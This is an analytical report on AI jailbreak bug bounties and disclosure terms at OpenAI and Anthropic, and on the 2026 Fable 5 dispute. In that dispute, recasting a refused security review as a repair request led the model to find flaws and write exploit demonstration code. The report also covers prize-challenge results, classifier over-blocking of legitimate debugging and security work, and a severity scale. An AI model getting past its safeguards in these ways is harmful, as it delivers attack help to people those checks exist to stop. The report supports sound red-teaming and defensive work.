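The next round opened in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited testing to GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, a version of the company's coding tool. It reduced the list to five questions and kept the $25,000 reward for the first prompt to clear all of them. It dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts, although OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success.

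In July 2026 OpenAI turned this round into a standing programme that accepts applications throughout the year. It also doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, 2026). Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, which left only GPT-5.6 in scope. OpenAI said it would tell researchers in the programme about later changes, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether GPT-6 Astra is now in scope. Based on internal and external tests, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra may still be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak.

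Requiring one prompt to clear every question is stricter than it may look. Suppose a prompt has an 80 per cent chance of getting a satisfactory answer to any given question, independent of the other results. In a single pass, it would clear five questions about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵) and ten questions about 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). Retries would improve those odds, and real questions vary in difficulty. Even so, a researcher whose prompt reliably gets answers to four out of five questions has found something dangerous, but could receive only a discretionary award.

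It makes sense for OpenAI to insist on a single prompt, because one that gets the model to answer every question is much more likely to work on questions the company never thought to ask. A skilled person with enough time might find a separate trick for each question, and each trick might be useless for anything else. In the first two rounds, OpenAI offered $15,000 more for a single prompt than for separate ones, which gives a rough idea of how much more it valued the general technique.

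The choice of domain matters as much as the number of questions, because a severe jailbreak can go unpaid if it falls outside the domain being tested. The universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite in their criticism of disclosure channels produced help with cyberattacks. It would not have met a challenge made up of biology questions, and the public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks unless OpenAI makes an exception.

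### Anthropic's paid and unpaid channels

Anthropic has raised its maximum reward while narrowing the subjects it covers. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased safeguard system, in either cybersecurity or CBRN weapons. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for getting past a newer version of the system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only for CBRN misuse. When that round ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or other public sites, if the jailbreaks revealed information related to biological threats.

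Under rules dated 16 March 2026, Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, and only in biology. Anthropic gives accepted participants the questions and free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the same classifiers as the public version. It uses an internal rubric to score how detailed and accurate the answers are, and the payment depends on the score, so a technique that works on every question can still earn less than the maximum. Participants never see the rubric, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, so they have little basis for disputing a low award.

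The paid programme no longer covers cybersecurity, but after the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic began inviting researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of that model through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties and disclosure programmes for others. Under the terms Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe, Anthropic pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing an NDA. Reporters may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

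On the latest dated rules for each, the four programmes compare as follows in December 2026.

| Programme and date of terms | Domain | Who can take part | Reward | Confidentiality | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Agents, company secrets, account integrity | Researchers who apply | Up to $7,500 | No terms in the launch announcement | OpenAI's safety and security teams |
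| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, July 2026 | Biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | NDA | OpenAI |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Biology | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 per novel universal jailbreak | NDA, including resolved findings | Anthropic |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak channel, mid-2026 | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; timing of publication agreed with Anthropic | Anthropic |

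Ines could use the last of these if her coding model were Fable 5. She would get no money, but she could eventually publish and take credit for her work. Some researchers will value that more than a bounty. Others need to earn a living from their findings and could earn far more by spending the same hours on a software bug.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic treats biology and cybersecurity differently because of outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. They argue that after the government's intervention, the company badly needed to show that it had a credible process for cyber jailbreaks. The timing supports this, since Anthropic announced the cyber channel on the day the export controls ended. But a software exploit loses much of its value once people install a patch, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous indefinitely. That difference would justify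 more secrecy about biological answers whatever the government had done, though it wouldn't explain why the cyber channel is unpaid.

Both paid biology programmes also exclude people who lack a record in the field. OpenAI, for example, asks applicants about their affiliation and experience. Selection limits the number of reports and keeps the questions from unvetted people, but it may turn away capable newcomers. The forum post suggests letting applicants prove themselves in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive, and having an AI model grade their attempts, which would save staff time. A developer could do this fairly cheaply, using harmless questions that its classifiers block only for the test.

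### What two prize challenges found

Anthropic has published results from two challenges with a fixed list of questions. Both used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are dated, but they give some idea of what a bounty for universal jailbreaks can measure.

The first was the two-month test of prototype classifiers. Its 183 participants found no universal jailbreak in at least 3,000 hours, although Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. A classifier that blocks too much is harder to defeat, so the result is weak evidence about any system a company could sell. Anthropic then built a version that increased refusals by only 0.38 per cent, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

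The second challenge, open to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, used questions about chemical weapons. Two days after it opened, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first participant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats and spent roughly 3,700 hours in total. Four participants passed every level, all in the last two of the seven planned days.

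The only technique Anthropic accepted as universal came from a team of two. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* explains that the two participants who missed the criteria had passed with several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid all four a total of $55,000, although it had announced $30,000 in prizes. It said the extra payments recognised the effort involved. They show that a developer can choose to reward good work that doesn't meet its definition of universal.

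Even with a fixed list of questions, a grader has to decide whether each answer is detailed enough. In the public challenge, Claude graded answers by how far they overlapped with those from an internal model without safeguards. It refused to grade about 1 per cent of submissions overall and 10 per cent for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that 0.26 per cent of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and regraded the work of two participants who had stopped one level short. The error rate was small, but when participants must answer every question on the list, they can lose the prize because of one wrong grade.

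The two results are compatible with equally strong defences, even though the prototype held and the later system failed. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours of effort, as in the public challenge. In 3,000 hours, participants would find 0.81 of them on average, and the probability of finding none would be e^(−0.81), or about 44 per cent. As a statistical rule of thumb, the true rate after no events in *n* hours could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, which here means one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. Both calculations are rough, because the systems and questions differed and an expert achieves more in an hour than a beginner.

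An unclaimed prize shows that the participants, with the time and skills they had, did not submit a technique that met the conditions. That is useful to know, especially if the developer publishes the number of participants and hours, as Anthropic did. But such a technique may still exist, and so may serious narrow jailbreaks, since a participant who got answers to nine of the ten questions in the first challenge would not have won.

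The size of the prize also affects the result. If one person had won the full $15,000 in the first challenge, the prize would have come to at most $5 for each hour the group worked. The equivalent in the public challenge was about $15. People with better-paid work might not take part at those rates, and a criminal with a working jailbreak would have little reason to hand it over. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on a black market if legitimate channels don't pay well. Both companies have raised their biology rewards, which makes an unclaimed prize somewhat more informative.

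Anthropic pointed out that the public challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged during the week, whereas it could normally have investigated suspicious users and updated its defences. Real attackers do have one advantage over the participants, since they face no deadline.

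### The dispute over confidentiality

OpenAI put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" from its first three biology rounds under NDA, and its standing programme also requires an NDA. Anthropic's NDA covers jailbreaks, resolved or not, as well as the questions, the classifiers and the models that participants tested. Without Anthropic's consent, participants may reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it.

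Developers want secrecy because a published jailbreak could help someone cause serious harm before the company has a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who object to the present terms, accept this reason. Anthropic also accounts for this risk in its draft severity scale. One of the scale's four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and Anthropic gives zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the full score if it is already public. Publication can still be risky after a fix, because a classifier rarely blocks a technique every time and a small variation on a published method might still work. The list of questions is sensitive too, because it shows which information experts consider most dangerous.

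Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to NDAs that have no time limit. They write that in ordinary software security, researchers used to accept an embargo of a few months and could privately warn other affected parties in the meantime. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, particularly when payment is uncertain. They suspect that the agreements now protect developers' reputations more than the public. They offer no direct evidence of motive, but an NDA that outlasts the repair does spare a company embarrassment, whether or not the company intended that.

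The most serious practical problem concerns jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant who has reported such a jailbreak to one developer may then warn the others. If not, the NDA can leave another company's model exposed to an attack that its staff could have blocked. The need for secrecy only weakly justifies this, because a private warning to another developer's safety team would not make the technique public.

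Anthropic is under no such restriction when it receives a report. It reserves the right to use, share or publish anything participants submit, for safety research and related purposes. It also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have agreed to share information of this kind. A warning may therefore reach other companies without the researcher's help, but the researcher can't make sure that it does. The public can't see how often the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to publish this.

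Anthropic follows more open rules elsewhere. When it finds flaws in other organisations' software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days if the flaws are critical or high in severity and after 45 days otherwise, unless it has a compelling security reason not to. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers its systems and services, encourages researchers to work with other AI organisations. Anthropic also accepts jailbreak reports through the cyber channel for Fable 5 without requiring the reporter to stay silent. None of these arrangements covers biological weapons, so Anthropic could fairly say that they carry less risk.

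Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose terms that would address much of that concern. Researchers would keep the harmful outputs and the full prompts secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also notify governments and any other developer whose models were affected. A general description might still give an attacker a hint, so the developer would need some say over the wording, but not a veto over any mention of the finding.

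The NDAs may also deter the people the bounties are meant to attract. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions to the GPT-5.5 biology bounty on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Users complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission, and one user interested in the area thought an NDA was a lot to ask. A handful of comments can't show how many skilled researchers stay away, but if many do, an unclaimed prize is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Participants who might know that the model is unsafe have also agreed not to discuss it.

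## The Fable 5 dispute over generated exploit code

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as a version of its most capable model that the public could use safely. In April it had given Mythos, the first model of that class, only to selected organisations, starting with 12 US technology and financial companies. Mythos could find unknown software flaws and combine them into complete attacks without human help (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). Anthropic wanted those companies to patch their software before attackers had similar tools.

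Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its trusted partners on the same day. Lawfare, a national security publication, describes Fable 5 as the same model with stricter guardrails and a new name. The safeguards alone therefore kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. When a user asked for something sensitive, such as help with an exploit, the system passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

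Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The company kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate any jailbreaks found later.

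### Pliny's claim

Shortly after the release, a pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator, well known for jailbreaking AI models, claimed on X to have bypassed Fable 5's restrictions. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The hacker also published what they said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

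Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models. It added that the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse were still working, and that a wider review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got past them to obtain dangerous material.

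This reply depends on Anthropic's narrow definition of a true jailbreak, which has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. But the company also counts trained refusals among its safeguards, and Pliny may well have defeated some of those. Outsiders can't easily check the claim that other models wrote some of the answers, because Anthropic holds the usage records. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, simply wrote that the restriction on creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Anthropic later explained that it doesn't try to keep its system prompts secret and publishes them itself.

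Pliny's posts and Amazon's report are easy to confuse because they came in the same week. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* cites claims by Amazon and another, unnamed researcher as reasons for the government's alarm. Anthropic attributes the export order to the Amazon report alone, as do most accounts of the decision.

### From Amazon's report to the export order

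Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to receive Mythos. It isn't clear why Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5. Fortune (2026) cited a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

The most detailed public description of the tests is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, a post by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, who read the report. Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code with deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a request for a security review but complied with an ordinary request to repair the code. After further manual work, the researchers had scripts that tested the patches. Anthropic's later account adds that in one case the model produced code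 showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and said he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other developers' leading models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

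Accounts differ on what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

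The order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Since Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, it shut the models off for everyone. Some export specialists doubted that the department had the authority to do this, because people use the models remotely and, according to the cybersecurity news site teiss, the regulations do not control remote access.

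The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. If several concerns led to the order, it is weak evidence of how seriously the government took Amazon's finding alone.

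Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks were deadlocked by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was withdrawing the controls after an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other commitments, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier by then, so the government could lift the order without accepting that the original finding was trivial.

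### Why the government saw a failed safeguard

David Sacks, a co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, set out the administration's position on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had bypassed the guardrails that separate the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei declined and that the government then acted "reluctantly". He argued that nobody could call a bypass minor if it let people operate a cyberweapon.

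Much of this argument rests on Anthropic's own statements. The company had told governments and customers that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and that Fable 5 was safe because of its safeguards. Days later, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to give help it had just refused. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the reported result as dual-use cyber help that the model was not supposed to provide. An official who had agreed to the release because of those safeguards had good reason to ask what other requests would get past them.

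The simplicity of the request also supports the government's case. A method that takes no special skill is available to more attackers than one that takes months to develop, and Anthropic itself presented the technique as relatively simple, though it described the flaws as minor. People also ask coding models for repairs so often that a classifier can't flag every such request. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, points out that Fable 5 had to find the vulnerabilities to fix them, so an attacker could use the same process to locate flaws in someone else's code.

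Some officials' claims went well beyond the available evidence. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* relays a claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Moussouris's description of the report includes no such finding, and Kahn concluded that the technique had not unlocked Mythos's most potent capabilities. On 12 June Anthropic said it understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The other companies may have had separate findings, but their reported calls to officials do not show what those were.

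The government also objected to Anthropic's response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access, instead of "dismissing as isolated" what Amazon found. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. President Trump later seemed to side with Anthropic on this point. He said the company had "behaved very responsibly" and responded very quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

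Amazon has said much less. Its spokesperson would only say that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that, according to some people familiar with Amazon's concerns, Fable's ability to write proofs of concept worried the company most. If so, Amazon's main concern was the one part of its findings that Anthropic didn't mention in its 12 June statement, which discussed finding and fixing flaws. Anthropic described the exploit demonstration in its 30 June post.

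### Anthropic's replication test

Anthropic's main defence is that Amazon's researchers could have obtained everything Fable 5 gave them from weaker models. To test this, the company tried to reproduce the report's results with other models, including its own and competitors'.

For the vulnerabilities, Anthropic says that many less capable models could find the same ones, and it names Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For the exploit demonstration, it says that every model it tested could produce the same thing. It lists eight:

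- six older or smaller models in all but name from two US developers: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, along with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Claude Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable 5 blocks a request
- Kimi K2.7

The inclusion of Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model, helps Anthropic's case most. If Haiku 4.5 can write the demonstration, an attacker gains very little by getting Fable 5 to write it. Anthropic had also said on 12 June that other public models could find the vulnerabilities without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

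Anthropic ran this test itself, on a report about its own product, while its most valuable models were offline. It says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, but describes the replication as its own testing. It doesn't say how many attempts each model needed, or whether staff told the models where to look. Confirming a flaw in a file someone has singled out is much easier than finding one in a large body of code. Others reached similar conclusions, though with less evidence. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, told Axios that Amazon's findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

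A larger limitation is that the test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were already known or deliberately planted. Known flaws make it easy to check a model's answers, but a test that uses them can't show what Fable 5 would find in code whose flaws nobody knows. If an ordinary repair request also worked on such code, Fable 5 might find vulnerabilities that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 would miss. Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos fairly describes the reported results, but the replication can't rule out that the technique could expose some.

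According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the versions of the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler had pointed to CAISI when a member of Congress asked who assessed the risks of such models, so its reported view counts in Anthropic's favour, although the public has only Anthropic's account of it. The model could still be a concern, because strong safeguards can have gaps.

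Anthropic also argued that every model has some jailbreaks, so the government's standard of recalling a product over one narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. This is a good argument against automatic recalls, but it doesn't settle how quickly a company should act on a particular report, which was the administration's other complaint.

### Why defenders called it ordinary work

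Moussouris doesn't think Amazon found a jailbreak. In her view, defenders need a model that can fix the bugs in a file, explain why the fixes matter and write tests to confirm they work. She calls this the find, fix and test loop and says defenders go through it every day. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and the team needs to test the patch to know whether to trust it.

Her opinion carries weight because she helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her assessment. She told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and said that Fable 5 was "working as intended". On 15 June she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read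 the report. But Anthropic chose her, and few other people could check her description of the report.

Moussouris had also seen export controls restrict defensive work. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Moussouris served in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders. She expected the Fable 5 order to do similar harm without hindering attackers.

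Many of Moussouris's colleagues agreed with her. Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and its signatories grew from more than 80 to nearly 150 within days. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good", and that security teams already used other models for the same tasks. But Moussouris said her colleagues had not read Amazon's report when they signed. They could speak with more authority about their own work and the harm of losing the models than about what Amazon had found.

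The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own description of its technology. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. If Mythos-class models are exceptional, it matters more whether Fable 5's safeguards hold. The defenders' argument about the task itself is better, since it doesn't depend on how Mythos compares with its competitors.

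That argument still has a gap, because a script that tests a patch can contain much the same code as a proof of concept. Moussouris describes scripts that test patches and Anthropic describes code that demonstrates an exploit, but they may be referring to the same code. An attacker could run such a script against a company that hasn't installed the patch.

### Placing the code in Anthropic's categories

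After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of cyber uses that its classifiers should and should not block, divided into four categories. Readers can use these categories to check the company's claim that Amazon had found only a borderline case.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 | Matching part of Amazon's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spyware, attacks on power or water systems | Block | None reported |
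| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better restrict access | The exploit demonstration, on a literal reading |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction | The vulnerabilities |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms | The patches |

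Most of Amazon's findings fit easily in the last two rows. If Anthropic's replication is right, other models could find the same vulnerabilities, which makes finding them a low-risk use. The safety margin covers much of this category, so it probably caused Fable 5 to refuse the security review, and the repair request got past it. Anthropic and Moussouris are close to agreement here. She thinks the model should do this work, and Anthropic says it would prefer to allow many of the uses that the margin blocks.

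The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. The category for finding vulnerabilities depends on whether other widely available models can also find them, but Anthropic states no such condition for exploit development. On a literal reading, Fable 5 should not have written the demonstration, even though Haiku 4.5 could write it too.

Anthropic could answer that "exploit development" means building something an attacker could use, and that a short demonstration for a known flaw is closer to a test. That would be reasonable, since some proofs of concept are far more dangerous than others, but it's unclear from the list where a test that triggers a vulnerability belongs. Without seeing the code, outsiders can't tell how close it came to a usable attack. The most natural conclusion is that a safeguard failed on the demonstration under Anthropic's later rules, and that the failure gave an attacker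 little or nothing.

Anthropic published the list after the dispute, so Amazon's researchers couldn't have used it to decide whether they had found a violation. The timing also gave Anthropic an opportunity to write the rules in its own favour. The rule on finding vulnerabilities supports Anthropic's position, but the rule on exploits counts against it, which suggests that the company didn't simply tailor the list to the case. Anthropic says that the categories may change.

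The list also shows how much legitimate work the safeguards exclude. It puts penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems, and bug bounty work in the high-risk category. Fable 5 should therefore refuse to help a researcher who hunts for software bugs with the owner's permission. Anthropic accepts that these activities are part of security professionals' daily work.

### How OpenAI's models compare

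The government did not restrict OpenAI's models, although Anthropic said GPT-5.5 could reproduce both the vulnerabilities and the demonstration. CyberScoop reported that the order also left out Daybreak, an OpenAI offering with a similar ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set.

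This makes sense if the government was regulating the underlying model, but less sense if the concern was the code, since the same demonstration counted as a breach when Fable 5 wrote it and drew no official response when GPT-5.5 did. The difference was that Anthropic had promised to block more. A wider safety margin gives people more opportunities to report crossing it, and if governments treat each crossing as a serious failure, developers have a reason to promise less.

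OpenAI has since adopted a similar division between public and specialist access. When it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and the company planned to expand access with less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme. At both companies, whether generated code counts as a safeguard failure therefore depends partly on who is asking, so the same proof of concept can be a failure in a public product and ordinary output in a restricted one.

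In June, the companies had no common standard for deciding such cases. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI was not in the initial group working on Anthropic's proposed severity scale.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained the new classifier while the models were offline, and says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, Fable 5 may provide some information, but Anthropic says it isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

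The figure applies only to that technique and is weak evidence about new variations on it. Retrying also improves the odds of getting through. If the classifier stopped exactly 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason, and a long series of blocked requests could alert Anthropic's monitoring staff. The calculation still shows why the company needs other safeguards behind the classifier.

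When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's test, Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The new classifier may therefore do little to keep those results from an attacker, unless Opus 4.8 also refuses. It would help mainly with harder targets, where Fable 5 might find vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 could not.

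Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the first part, at least for the specific technique, if Anthropic's figure is accurate. On the second prediction, Anthropic has conceded that there are more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so some of these false alarms affect people who aren't doing security work.

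Anthropic gives no figure for these extra false alarms, so outsiders can't weigh them against the 99 per cent. Even a small error rate could affect many users, because far more people ask a coding model to repair a program than try to misuse it. A blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, but a defender working on a difficult flaw may need the stronger one.

In August, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards, and it says the improved classifier allows many more harmless requests that the original had blocked. The update did not cover cybersecurity. Anthropic has promised to keep refining the cybersecurity classifier to distinguish misuse from legitimate work, but an attacker and a maintainer may request a repair with exactly the same words and code.

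## What generated code gives an attacker

If an attacker and a maintainer can send identical requests, the developer can't judge the answer by the wording of the request. It can ask whether the model broke a rule, or how the answer adds to what an attacker can already do. In June 2026 the US government mostly asked whether Fable 5 had done something its safeguards should have stopped, while Anthropic mostly asked whether the code was useful to someone who already had other models.

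Some benchmarks count broken rules. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, grades a system's answers under normal conditions and again under publicly known jailbreaks, then reports how far the share of answers that violate no rule falls. If that share dropped from 95 to 80 per cent, the "Resilience Gap" would be 15 percentage points. 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for AI models, also scores how much prohibited content a model produces. An assessor who counts breaches needs only the rules and the answers, and doesn't have to know what other tools can do.

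But a count of broken rules doesn't show which breach a developer should fix first. For that, the developer needs some estimate of harm. Developers will probably always have breaches to prioritize. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

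### How the severity scale works

Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 to give developers and governments common terms for discussing the risk of a jailbreak. Its five levels are CJS-0 (purely informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, so the step from high to critical is much larger than the step from low to medium.

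The assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, starting with capability gain. This measures how far one successful use of the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners, public exploit frameworks and other AI models. The top score, 4, is for output that matches a domain expert's work or significantly speeds up experts, and would have severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to tell the good answers from the bad ones.

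If capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however easy or widespread the technique may be. Otherwise the assessor goes on to the other three axes:

- **Breadth of capability gain** is the range of targets, tasks and types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to running an attack. A technique that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
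- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Between public techniques and those that take specialist work or stay confidential, Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes a middle step for techniques that standard red-team effort (testing by simulated attack) can uncover.

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation are easy to confuse because both involve expertise, the first in hacking and the second in getting results from a language model. A beginner might be able to run a jailbreak that would not help a professional intruder. El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on a Spanish security blog, interprets ease of weaponisation partly as whether someone can build the technique into a reliable tool.

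The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. Assessors may then raise that level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when one output is severe enough to need a response by itself, when no repair is available soon, or when the jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other open findings. A developer could still get a lower rating by scoring the axes too leniently, especially capability gain, where a zero ends the assessment.

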